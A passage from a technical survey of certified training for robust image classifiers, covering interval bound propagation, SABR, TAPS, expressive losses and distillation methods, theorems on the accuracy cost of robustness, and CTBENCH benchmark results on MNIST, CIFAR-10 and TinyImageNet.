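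Interval training lowers its loss partly by raising the margin at the centre of the box and partly by narrowing the interval around that margin, and the two often conflict. A smaller box gives a narrower interval to begin with, so training can use more of the network's capacity to classify correctly.

Shrinking the box also shrinks the output interval more than proportionally. A linear layer multiplies all widths by a fixed factor, between 10 and 100 for most layers that Müller and colleagues measured, but a ReLU's output width is not always proportional to its input width. If the input interval has centre −1 and half-width 0.5, the output is 0 throughout and has no width. If the half-width is 2, the input runs from −3 to 1 and the output from 0 to 1. Müller and colleagues proved that the average output width of a ReLU layer grows faster than the input width if interval centres are more often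 negative than positive. They observed this pattern in trained networks.

SABR is unsound because the worst input may lie outside the small box. If the attack had stopped at (0.9, 0) and τ were 0.02, the lower limit on the margin would be 0.22 and the loss would be 0.589, less than the true worst-case loss of 0.644.

### TAPS: intervals first, attacks afterwards

TAPS propagates interval bounds for the whole threat set through the network's first layers, which gives a box of possible hidden values. An attack then searches that box for values that make the remaining layers produce low margins.

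The box contains hidden values that no image produces, which tends to make the estimated loss too high. The attack may miss the worst point in the box, which lowers the estimate. Mao, Müller and colleagues designed TAPS so that these errors partly cancel. On a small network, SABR's average error in estimating the worst-case loss was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was about a fifth of SABR's.

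TAPS runs a separate attack for each rival class, because a single attack on the cross-entropy loss can miss a misclassified point in the box. The single attack searches for a point where the rivals' scores are high together, and the network may still classify that point correctly.

Training the first layers requires a gradient for the ends of each hidden interval. An attack does not supply one, so Mao, Müller and colleagues define it. For a hidden neuron with interval [ℓ, u], ℓ receives the full gradient when the attack's value is ℓ. Its share falls linearly to zero at the midpoint, so it receives half the gradient when the value is a quarter of the way up. The same rule, mirrored, applies to u in the upper half. A simpler rule would pass on a gradient only when the attack's value lies exactly at an end, but many values lie in between, so the first layers would receive too little information.

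The final training loss is

TAPS loss × IBP loss.

The loss includes the IBP factor because a network must be easy to verify as well as robust. By the product rule, each loss's gradient is multiplied by the other loss, so images on which both losses are low have little influence on training.

TAPS does not improve on IBP in the two-unit network. If TAPS switches from IBP to the attack after the hidden units, both units have the interval from 0.6 to 1.4. The attack sets both to 0.6, which gives the same margin as IBP, −0.3. Only a linear layer remains after the switch, and interval arithmetic is exact for a single margin computed linearly from a box. TAPS can help only if the part of the network after the switch has a hidden layer.

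### Expressive losses

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, proposed that these methods work mainly because they can be set anywhere between an attack and a bound. They call a family of losses expressive if one parameter, α, moves it continuously upwards from the attack loss at α = 0 to the bounded loss at α = 1. SABR meets this definition with α = τ/ε. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues added three simpler families:

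MTL-IBP loss = (1 − α) × attack loss + α × IBP loss

CC-IBP loss = cross-entropy at the margins (1 − α) × attack margin + α × IBP limit

Exp-IBP loss = (attack loss)^(1 − α) × (IBP loss)^α

MTL-IBP resembles Gowal and colleagues' objective, but it replaces the clean loss with the attack loss and keeps α constant instead of following a schedule. CC-IBP mixes the attack's margin with the IBP bound on the margin before calculating the loss. The mixed margin lies between the two, so the CC-IBP loss lies between the attack loss and the IBP loss.

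For the two-unit network, with an attack that finds the true worst case, the values are:

| Training loss | Setting | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | exact | 0.1 | 0.644 |
| Exp-IBP | α = 0.25 | – | 0.691 |
| CC-IBP | α = 0.25 | 0 | 0.693 |
| MTL-IBP | α = 0.25 | – | 0.697 |
| SABR | τ = ε/2 | −0.1 | 0.744 |
| IBP | full threat set | −0.3 | 0.854 |

The MTL-IBP loss is 0.75 × 0.644 + 0.25 × 0.854. At the same α, this loss is never below the CC-IBP or Exp-IBP loss. SABR and CC-IBP give the same margin in this small network, 0.1 − 0.4α at every α, but they differ in general.

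The best α depends on the radius. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues found the best compromise between clean and certified accuracy at an α between 0.001 and 0.01 for a radius of 2/255, and at about 0.5 for 8/255. Branch and bound works well at the small radius, so training needs to do little to make the network verifiable. It is less effective at the larger radius, so the interval term needs more weight. Even a weight of 0.001 can matter, probably because the interval loss of a network trained mainly on attacks is extremely large. As α rose, clean accuracy fell steadily, while certified accuracy sometimes rose and then fell.

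Müller, Eckert and colleagues had attributed their results to more precise estimates of the worst-case loss, as had Mao, Müller and colleagues. De Palma and colleagues tested this explanation by training CIFAR-10 networks with SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, using five values of α for each method and holding back a fifth of the training images. On 100 of the held-back images, they ran branch and bound for 15 seconds per margin to get a much tighter upper bound on the worst-case loss, and compared this bound with the training loss.

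The network with the best combination of clean and worst-case loss was not always the one whose training loss was closest to this limit. At 2/255, the best networks had training losses above the limit. The limit is never below the true worst-case loss, so these training losses overestimated it, and a more accurate estimate would not have given a better network. At 8/255, the best networks had training losses below the limit. This result is harder to interpret because the limit may have been well above the true worst-case loss.

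The tuned methods also reached similar accuracies, which suggests that the choice of α matters more than how a method combines the two losses. In their main comparison with earlier work, however, De Palma and colleagues followed common practice and tuned on the test images. This can make a carefully tuned method look better than it would on new data.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

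Two methods from 2026 add a second network to these losses through knowledge distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student, and it has better clean accuracy than certified networks.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, train the student with

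AD-CERT loss = (1 − α) × KL(teacher's probabilities for x, student's probabilities for x′) + α × IBP loss,

where x is the unmodified image and x′ is the result of an attack on the student. This is MTL-IBP with a different attack term. In MTL-IBP, that term compares the student's probabilities with the label, which gives the correct class a probability of 1. AD-CERT replaces the label with the teacher's probabilities. The IBP term still uses the true label.

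With an ordinary label, the attack loss keeps falling however large the student's margins get, but with a teacher it is lowest when the student's margins under attack equal the teacher's margins on the unmodified image. If the teacher scores the cat photograph 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for truck, the student's target margins are 1 over dog and 3 over truck. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes training smoother.

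The new attack term is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Suppose there are two classes, the teacher gives the correct one a probability of 0.7, and the student's worst-case margin is 10. Its worst-case loss is then about 0.00005, but the KL divergence is about 2.4 because the student is much more confident than the teacher.

The student must be trained on attacked images to acquire the teacher's robustness. In a test without the IBP term, Melis and colleagues trained students to match the outputs of a teacher that had 42.5% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A student trained only on unmodified images reached 0.5%, while one trained on attacked images reached 41.6%.

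De Palma's method, CC-Dist, uses the teacher's features, which are the values that enter its last linear layer. The loss is

CC-Dist loss = CC-IBP loss + β × feature distance.

The teacher replaces nothing in the CC-IBP loss, which still uses the label. It supplies an additional target for the student's last hidden layer. For each feature, the method mixes the student's value under attack with the two ends of its IBP interval:

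low = (1 − α) × attacked value + α × lower end

high = (1 − α) × attacked value + α × upper end

It then takes whichever of low and high is further from the teacher's value on the unmodified image, squares the difference, and sums the squares over all features. At α = 0, this sum is the squared distance between the student's features on the attacked image and the teacher's features on the unmodified one. At α = 1, it is a sound upper bound on that distance for the whole threat set, because the point of an interval furthest from a given value is always an endpoint. De Palma sets β to 5 divided by the number of features.

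In the two-unit network, the features are h₁ and h₂. Under the attack at (0.8, 0), both equal 0.8, and their intervals run from 0.6 to 1.4. At α = 0.25, the low value for each feature is 0.75 and the high value is 0.95. If the teacher's features are both 1, the low value is farther from 1, so the feature distance is 2 × 0.25² = 0.125. With β = 5/2, the total loss is 0.693 + 0.313 = 1.006. The two low values also give the CC-IBP margin, 0.75 + 0.75 − 1.5 = 0. De Palma proved that the margin can be computed this way whenever the last layer is linear, using the high value instead for any feature with a negative weight in that layer.

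De Palma's verifier certified 64.4% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 for the student and 1.2% for the teacher, so the student's certificates do not come from the teacher. The teacher's robustness still matters, since students of ordinarily trained teachers did worse.

AD-CERT does not meet the definition of an expressive loss, because at α = 0 it is not the usual attack loss. Yet when Melis and colleagues trained AD-CERT and CC-Dist with the same teacher on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 5.4 points higher and its clean accuracy was 1.8 points lower. This is evidence that a loss can work well without being strictly expressive. The size of the difference is less certain, because both methods used settings chosen for AD-CERT. CC-Dist's certified accuracy was 59.8% in that comparison but 64.6% in De Palma's own experiments.

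## What proofs say about the accuracy cost

Some of the accuracy cost may be unavoidable for any robust classifier, and the rest may come from training with a particular bound, such as IBP. Researchers have proved theorems about both, but each theorem depends on an assumption about the data or the network that may not hold for photographs or practical networks.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

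Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are each normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time. If η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of d = 10,000 weak features has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

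An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η, here 0.06, can subtract 2ηy from each weak feature, turning its mean from ηy into −ηy. The weak features are then distributed exactly as they would be for the opposite label, and the averaging classifier is right only 0.13% of the time. The attacker cannot reverse x₁, because flipping its sign requires a change of at least 1.

The theorem covers every classifier, including those that combine all the features:

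if clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p).

At p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The proof relies on the examples in which x₁ and the weak features indicate different labels. These make up 5% of the clean data, and the weak features are right in all of them, so a classifier with a 1% error rate can follow x₁ in at most a fifth of them. The attack reverses the weak features, so 95% of the examples now contain a disagreement, and x₁ is right in all of these. They have the same distribution as the clean disagreements, so the classifier cannot tell the two apart and still follows x₁ at most a fifth of the time. It is therefore right on at most 0.2 × 95% = 19% of the attacked examples. Using the permitted errors to contradict x₁ and the weak features where they agree would gain less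 accuracy under attack.

More training data would not help, since the theorem also limits a classifier that knows the distribution exactly. The training method does matter. Tsipras and colleagues proved that ordinary training of a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% adversarial accuracy when η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975. Adversarial training gives a classifier that relies on x₁ alone, with both accuracies equal to p. At p = 0.95, adversarial training therefore lowers clean accuracy by at most five points, much less than the 23.8-point drop measured for interval training on CIFAR-10.

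The theorem requires that the reliable feature, x₁, is sometimes wrong and that the attacker can reverse all the others. If x₁ always matched the label (p = 1), it alone would give perfect clean and robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels with little correlation to the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. This supports the mechanism on simple images. It is much harder to test whether the robust features of photographs are too unreliable for high accuracy, because nobody has a list of those features.

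### Classes that are far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that accuracy and robustness do not conflict in image classification. They call classes r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, where the distance between two images is the largest difference in any single pixel value. They prove that r-separated classes always allow a classifier with perfect accuracy under every change of size up to r.

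The classifier measures the distance from the input to each complete class and predicts the nearest. An unmodified image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. Changing the image by r alters each distance by at most r, so the changed image is at most r from its own class and at least r from the others.

They then measured real datasets, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between images from different classes is 0.212 (about 54 brightness steps) for two training images and 0.220 for a test image and a training image. Both distances are far above 2ε, which is 0.062 at the usual radius of 8/255. Classes in MNIST and a subset of the photograph collection ImageNet are also more than 2ε apart, as are those in a set of house-number photographs, after the removal of a few duplicate or very noisy examples.

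The theorem requires separation between all the images each class could ever produce, which a sample cannot establish. The task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed would pass the same test, yet no classifier for it is both very accurate and robust. With 10,000 weak features, two examples with opposite labels almost always differ by a large amount in at least one feature. Even the closest such pair among 50,000 examples would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, over 60 times the attacker's radius of 0.06. As Yang and colleagues point out, the classes overlap because a normal distribution has no limits, but the overlap doesn't show up in a sample.

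Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove that a classifier could be perfectly accurate and robust on the whole distribution. The measurements show only that some function classifies the existing images robustly, and a network still has to learn such a function from the training images alone. In their experiment on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached about 93% accuracy under attack on the training images but 43.5% on the test images. They attribute the accuracy lost through robust training to this failure to generalise. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also identifies generalisation as the difficulty in learning robust classifiers, and emphasises the amount of training data. But a large gap between training and test accuracy could also appear in a task where accuracy and robustness really do conflict, because a network can memorise its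 training examples.

Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, found that the conflict can affect some features and not others. They studied linear classifiers on normally distributed inputs, in the limit where the number of features and the number of training examples grow in proportion. The inputs consist of blocks of features that differ in how much they vary, how much they matter for the label and how easily an attacker can change them. For a linear classifier, the worst case has an exact formula:

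worst-case margin = margin − ε × (size of the weights),

where the size counts the weights in strongly defended directions more heavily.

Tanner and colleagues proved that, for a given level of label noise, the clean error depends only on the angle between the learned weights and the weights that generated the labels. A defence therefore reduces clean accuracy only if it increases this angle. They found that training can defend some directions without losing accuracy, while defending others reduces it. Photographs are not normally distributed and image classifiers are not linear, so the analysis cannot identify which directions in real images can be defended without losing accuracy. It does show that accuracy and robustness can conflict over one set of features, as in the Tsipras construction, without conflicting over all of them.

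### Images with uncertain labels

A blurred photograph may show a cat or a dog. If 80% of the photographs that look exactly like it show cats, every classifier is wrong on at least 20% of them. The Bayes error is this unavoidable error averaged over all inputs. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) uses the Bayes error to derive a limit on certified accuracy.

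One proof starts by spreading each example evenly over its threat set, which blurs the distribution of each class. This blurring provably never lowers the Bayes error. A classifier that is right throughout a threat set is also right at a random point in it, so a classifier's robust error cannot be lower than the Bayes error of the blurred data.

Zhang and Sun measured how blurring changes the Bayes error on two artificial datasets, each with two features, at ε = 0.15. The error rose from 8.54% to 9.24% on the Moons dataset and from 5.39% to 9.66% on the Chan dataset. On Chan, blurring also changed which class was more likely in the central region. A classifier that follows the blurred data there will be less accurate on clean inputs, whereas the higher Bayes error after blurring limits only robust accuracy.

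To get a stricter limit, Zhang and Sun take the most accurate classifier for the blurred data and count every input close to its decision boundary as an error. They calculate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255 cannot exceed 67.49%. The best method of 2023 reached 62.84%. They estimate the ordinary Bayes error of CIFAR-10 at no more than 5.2%, so most of the error at the 67.49% limit comes from blurring the data and counting inputs near the boundary as errors.

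There are two reasons to doubt the figure of 67.49%. One is that the formula does not hold for every classifier. Suppose the inputs lie on a line divided into strips of width 3ε, and the probability of class A alternates between 51% and 49% from strip to strip. Two-thirds of each strip is within ε of an edge, and the remaining third has an error of 49%, so the formula gives a robust error of about 83%. A classifier that always predicts class A has a robust error of only 50%. A classifier that avoids complicated boundaries can therefore have a lower robust error than the supposed limit.

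The calculation also requires the distribution of each class, which nobody knows for photographs. Zhang and Sun estimated it with kernel density estimation, which replaces each image with a smooth bump and adds up the bumps. In 3,072 dimensions, the chosen width of the bumps can largely determine how much the classes appear to overlap. If the complete classes were as far apart as the nearest samples that Yang and colleagues measured, blurring by 2/255 could not make them overlap, and the limit would be 100%.

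Zhang and Sun respond to the separation argument by arguing that photography and compression lose information, so some labels must be uncertain. They also cite a study in which human annotators did not settle on a single label for over a third of the CIFAR-10 images they examined. This evidence makes some Bayes error plausible but does not support a particular limit on robustness.

The 67.49% limit would also apply to adversarially trained networks. One network in the benchmark by Mao, Balauca and Vechev had 72.41% adversarial accuracy at the same radius. If the limit is correct, the attacks missed adversarial examples for at least 4.9% of the test images. This is possible, since their verifier ran out of time before it could rule it out.

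Developers could accept a classifier that withstands most changes in the threat set instead of all of them. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) shows that such a classifier's error is at least the Bayes error for full robustness in a much smaller threat set, so uncertain labels restrict these classifiers less than fully robust ones.

### What interval bounds can certify

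Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box of inputs. So if interval training reduces accuracy more than robustness itself does, the reason is not that networks with tight interval bounds can compute only simple functions.

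The theorem is possible because, as with the two-unit network, the same function can have different interval bounds in different networks. Consider a function that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and then stays at 0. Both of these networks compute it:

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

For inputs between 0 and 2, the true outputs range from 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 2 for the network with the sum. In the nested network, the inner expression ranges from −1 to 1 and the outer ReLU removes the negative part, which gives the exact range. Baader and colleagues use this kind of clipping throughout their construction. They cut the function into thin horizontal slices, build each slice from small bumps on a grid, and clip the result so that no slice adds more error than its own height. At most four slices add to the error.

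So for any trained network there is another that is about as accurate, and IBP can certify it about as well as a complete verifier can certify the original. The theorem's assumptions hold for photographs, but it sets no limit on the network's size. For CIFAR-10 images, a grid with only two points per dimension has 2³⁰⁷² points, a number with 925 digits. Baader and colleagues also give no method for finding such a network by training. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to a broad class of other activation functions. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) reports that the 2020 paper also showed that converting an arbitrary network into a form that intervals can certify is NP-hard.

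Mirman and colleagues proved that, even for a dataset of three points on a line, no ReLU network allows IBP to certify all the points at every radius below 1. The points −2 and 2 have negative labels and 0 has a positive one, so the midpoints between neighbours are −1 and 1. The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which computes 1 − |x|, is robust at every radius below 1. But for inputs between −c and c, IBP gives its output a lower bound of 1 − 2c, which is positive only if c is below 0.5. IBP can certify some other networks at larger radii.

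Such a network must change sign exactly at −1 and 1, so its output is 0 at both. The proof shows that whenever a network has the same output at two inputs, the interval-arithmetic bounds for some smaller interval strictly between them include that output. The bounds for some interval strictly between −1 and 1 therefore include 0, so IBP cannot certify that interval.

This is compatible with the existence theorem, which guarantees a network for any fixed radius below 1, such as 0.99. The impossibility arises only when certification must reach the midpoint. Image benchmarks use much smaller radii. The midpoint between the closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes is 0.106 from each, while the usual radii are 0.031 and 0.008. Mirman and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation of the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, but it does not apply at these radii.

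Another of their theorems covers smaller radii, but only for networks with one hidden layer. It applies to points spaced two units apart on a line, with alternating labels. IBP cannot certify ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more such points at radius α, however many neurons the hidden layer has. At α = 0.5, IBP fails on nine or more points. Each change of label needs neurons that bend the function, and a neuron that switches on stays on at every point further in the same direction, so the intervals at the ends of the row become too wide. This limit does not apply to image classifiers either, because they have several hidden layers.

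### Functions without exact bounds

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) examines which functions a ReLU network can represent so that the calculated bounds are exact on every box. It considers functions made of straight or flat pieces, the kind ReLU networks compute, and compares IBP with the linear relaxations described earlier and with methods that relax several neurons jointly.

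| Function | IBP | CROWN-type and triangle relaxations | Joint relaxation of several neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input, only rising or only falling | possible | possible | possible |
| One input, convex, such as the absolute value | impossible | possible | possible |
| One input, any straight pieces | impossible | open question | possible |
| Two inputs, such as max(x, y) | impossible | impossible | not studied |

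Relaxations can give loose bounds even for the maximum of two numbers, which a network can compute as y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, so does their maximum. IBP gives an upper limit of 2, because it adds the largest y to the largest ReLU output. The triangle relaxation bounds the ReLU above by (x − y + 1)/2, which lowers the limit to 1.5. Baader, Müller and colleagues proved that no ReLU network for this function makes the triangle relaxation exact on every box. The exact range is easy to find without a relaxation, because the maximum never falls when x or y grows, so its smallest and largest values are at the lowest and highest corners of the box.

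These impossibility results depend on requiring exact bounds. By the existence theorem, even IBP bounds can come arbitrarily close to exact for all the functions in the table. A certificate needs only a lower bound above zero, so a loose bound can be enough for a photograph that the network classifies with a large margin. Still, the results suggest that a tighter relaxation gives a network of limited size more ways to represent a function. Baader, Müller and colleagues therefore expect tighter relaxations to allow more accurate networks if researchers can solve the optimisation problems that make them hard to train with.

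### When interval bounds are tight

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, worked out what exact interval bounds require of the weights. They analysed deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrices without ReLUs. For two layers with matrices W₁ and W₂ and a threat set of radius ε, the half-widths of the output intervals are

exact: |W₂W₁|ε

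IBP: |W₂||W₁|ε,

where ε stands for a vector with that value for every input. The exact calculation multiplies the matrices first, so positive and negative terms can cancel. IBP removes the minus signs first. The propagation tightness is the exact half-width divided by the IBP half-width. It equals 1 if IBP is exact and approaches 0 as the bounds become looser.

In the two-unit network from earlier examples, both ReLUs stay on at ε = 0.2. The exact half-width of the margin is 0.4 and the IBP half-width is 0.8, so the tightness is 0.5. Increasing x₂ raises the margin through one hidden unit and lowers it through the other.

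Mao and colleagues proved that this is the only source of looseness in a two-layer linear network. IBP is exact if and only if, for each input and output, no two paths through the hidden layer have effects of opposite sign. If no weight is zero, this condition severely restricts what the network can compute, because the sign of each input's effect on each output must be the product of one sign for the input and one for the output. With d inputs and d outputs, training can choose only 2d − 1 of the d² signs freely, or 199 of 10,000 when d = 100. For example, if brightening either of two pixels raises the score for cat, and brightening the first also raises the score for dog, then brightening the second must raise the score for dog too.

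If zero weights leave each hidden unit dependent on a single input, there is only one path from each input to each output, and the effects can have any signs. But this needs at least as many hidden units as inputs, and the hidden layer can't combine pixels. Mao and colleagues proved a related result, that compressing the input into fewer dimensions makes the bounds loose, so width is important in a trained network.

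Before training, width has the opposite effect. Mao and colleagues showed that tightness at random starting weights falls as a power of the width and exponentially with depth. As in Shi and colleagues' analysis of starting weights, interval widths add up without cancelling, so for n random terms they grow like n, while the exact sum grows like √n. For normally distributed weights and a large hidden layer of n units, the tightness of two layers is about 1.25/√n, or 0.125 for 100 units. Each further layer of the same width multiplies the tightness by about the same factor, so with 100 units per hidden layer, four layers have a tightness of about 0.002. Interval training then has to raise the tightness, and does so by pushing the weights towards the restrictive sign pattern.

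These theorems concern weights rather than images, and they assume a linear network. A ReLU network behaves like a linear one only while the same neurons stay on, which usually requires the change to the image to be very small. At the radii used for CIFAR-10, some neurons switch on or off, so applying the theorems to practical networks relies on experiments. The accuracy lost also depends on the images, because the sign restriction is harmless if a good classifier already satisfies it. That is unlikely for photographs, where detecting an edge means comparing bright and dark pixels, and different classes need opposite comparisons. Mao and colleagues note that a network can be robust without high tightness, so methods such as SABR, which restrict the weights less, may still produce robust networks.

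## Benchmark measurements of the accuracy cost

The theorems don't determine how much accuracy certified training loses on real images, so the loss has to be measured in experiments. Most researchers test on the same few image datasets with the same network, and limit the verifier's time per image. Their scores still differ, partly because they tuned the methods with different amounts of effort and for different goals.

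### The standard test

The test uses three datasets, each with 10,000 test images. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the radii are 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. For CIFAR-10, they are 2/255 and 8/255. For TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images, the radius is 1/255.

The usual network, CNN7, has more than ten million parameters. It consists of five convolutional layers, which pass small filters over the image, and two fully connected layers. Batch normalisation and a ReLU follow every layer except the last.

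Mao and colleagues built the CTBENCH benchmark on this test. For each test image, they try to prove robustness with interval bounds, then with CROWN-IBP, then with branch and bound. If 1,000 seconds pass without a proof, the image counts as uncertified.

Earlier papers usually copied scores for competing methods from other publications, although the verifiers, training schedules and amounts of tuning differed. Mao and colleagues retrained every method with one program and tuned the settings for each. They also corrected errors in how earlier programs handled batch normalisation. For IBP on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the published certified accuracy was 93.10%. Retraining with the new program gave 93.18% with the published settings and 93.80% with better ones, so tuning accounts for most of the gain in this case.

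Tuning the older method, IBP, also reduced the newer methods' apparent advantage over it. In the published MNIST scores at a perturbation radius of 0.3, IBP left 6.90% of the images uncertified and the best newer methods left 6.38%. In the new benchmark, the figures were 6.20% and 6.05%.

### Clean and certified accuracy in CTBENCH

The table gives clean accuracy in per cent, followed by certified accuracy for the certified training methods.

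| Dataset and radius | Ordinary | Adversarial | IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50 | 99.47 | 98.87 / 98.26 | 99.08 / 98.40 | 99.18 / 98.37 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | 99.43 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 98.74 / 93.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 88.67 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 78.82 / 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 78.71 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 54.28 / 35.41 |
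| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 46.78 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

The accuracy costs, in percentage points, are:

| Dataset and radius | Adversarial | IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2.6 | 23.8 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.6 | 42.8 | 38.6 | 37.0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 1.2 | 21.2 | 17.4 | 12.0 |

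Certified training lowers accuracy by at most one point on MNIST, but by at least 12 points on photographs, even with the best of these methods. MTL-IBP loses about the same number of points on TinyImageNet as on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. On TinyImageNet, however, this is a quarter of the ordinary network's correct answers, compared with about a seventh on CIFAR-10, because the ordinary network classifies fewer than half of the TinyImageNet images correctly.

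At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, certified training reduces clean accuracy far more than adversarial training does and offers little extra protection against known attacks. The MTL-IBP network's clean accuracy is 24.4 points lower than that of a network trained with standard adversarial training, while its adversarial accuracy is nearly the same (36.02% versus 35.93%). Its main benefit is therefore the proof of robustness. EDAC, a newer form of adversarial training, reaches 42.48% adversarial accuracy with a clean accuracy of 78.95%.

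The choice of method matters much more at the small radius. At 2/255, MTL-IBP improves on IBP by 11.3 points of clean accuracy and 8.4 points of certified accuracy. At 8/255, the gains are 5.8 and 0.13 points. When Mao and colleagues repeated the training at 8/255 with three random seeds, IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP did not differ clearly in certified accuracy. The averages were 34.99%, 34.97% and 35.23%, with standard deviations of 0.28, 0.62 and 0.18 points.

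TAPS falls between IBP and SABR at 2/255, with 74.44% clean and 61.27% certified accuracy. Combining TAPS with SABR raises these to 77.05% and 64.21%.

The methods also tend to fail on the same images, so some images seem to be hard for every method in this family. At 8/255, six certified networks trained in different ways all failed on 5,206 of the 10,000 test images and all succeeded on 2,268. If their failures had been independent, the expected numbers would have been 766 and 18.

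### What the verifier contributes

Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. The next table shows the percentage of all CIFAR-10 test images that Mao and colleagues certified at each stage of verification at 2/255.

| Training | Interval bounds | CROWN-IBP | Branch and bound | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
| TAPS | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 | 62.62 |
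| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 | 65.56 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 | 67.69 |

Interval bounds alone certify nearly all the inputs that can be certified for the IBP network, but almost none for the MTL-IBP network. With the two verifiers that need little compute, IBP would rank first and MTL-IBP last. Part of the newer methods' higher clean accuracy therefore depends on verifiers that can find harder proofs.

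The MTL-IBP network took about 10 hours to train and 75 hours to certify with those proofs. This is acceptable for a one-off test, but De Palma notes that branch and bound is too slow to check each new input in real time. A system that has to certify every input before acting on it would need a network that can be certified with bounds that are quick to compute, which would mean a larger loss of accuracy.

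The time limit for verification has little effect on comparisons between networks that were trained for verification. Kaulen and colleagues verified ten MTL-IBP networks at a radius of 2/255. This took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and 208 hours with a limit of 100 seconds. The shorter limit gave slightly lower scores, but mostly the same networks scored highest. The choice of verifier may matter even less, since two branch-and-bound verifiers disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 images in a test by Mao and colleagues at the same radius.

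Certified accuracy is harder to judge for adversarially trained networks, because Mao and colleagues' estimate of about zero rests on only ten images per network, too few to rule out a substantial value on TinyImageNet. De Palma ran a verifier for up to 600 seconds per image on a similar adversarially trained network and certified 17.4% of the first 500 test images. If that rate held for all images, a random sample of ten would include no certifiable images about 15% of the time. At this small radius, a network that loses only about a point of clean accuracy may therefore still be provably robust on some images. On CIFAR-10, De Palma certified 1.2% of images at 2/255 and none at 8/255, which agrees with Mao and colleagues' estimate.

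### Why a single setting misleads

Every certified training method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and a paper usually reports one choice. At 2/255, the MTL-IBP network in the original paper had 80.11% clean and 63.24% certified accuracy, while the version in CTBENCH had 78.82% and 64.41%. The second network's certified accuracy is 1.2 points higher, but the first has a slightly higher sum of the two accuracies, because the original researchers tuned for that sum and Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy.

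Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare methods by their Pareto fronts. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both clean and certified accuracy and better on one of them. A method's Pareto front consists of the networks found for it that none of the others dominate. Along the front, clean accuracy can rise only if certified accuracy falls. If one method's front lies above another's everywhere, that method is the better choice however the developer weighs the two accuracies. If the fronts cross, the choice depends on how much clean accuracy the developer is willing to lose.

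To find the fronts, they searched over 12 to 14 settings at once for each method, including the learning rate, the length of the schedules, the training radius and the weights in the loss. The search worked as follows:

1. Train ten networks with random settings and measure the clean accuracy of each, along with the certified accuracy that cheap verifiers can prove.
2. Fit a statistical model to each of the two accuracies. The model predicts the result of untried settings and how uncertain that prediction is.
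3. Train a network with the settings that promise the largest improvement to the front, and update the models.
4. Stop after 100 networks, repeat the search with two other random seeds, and merge the three fronts.
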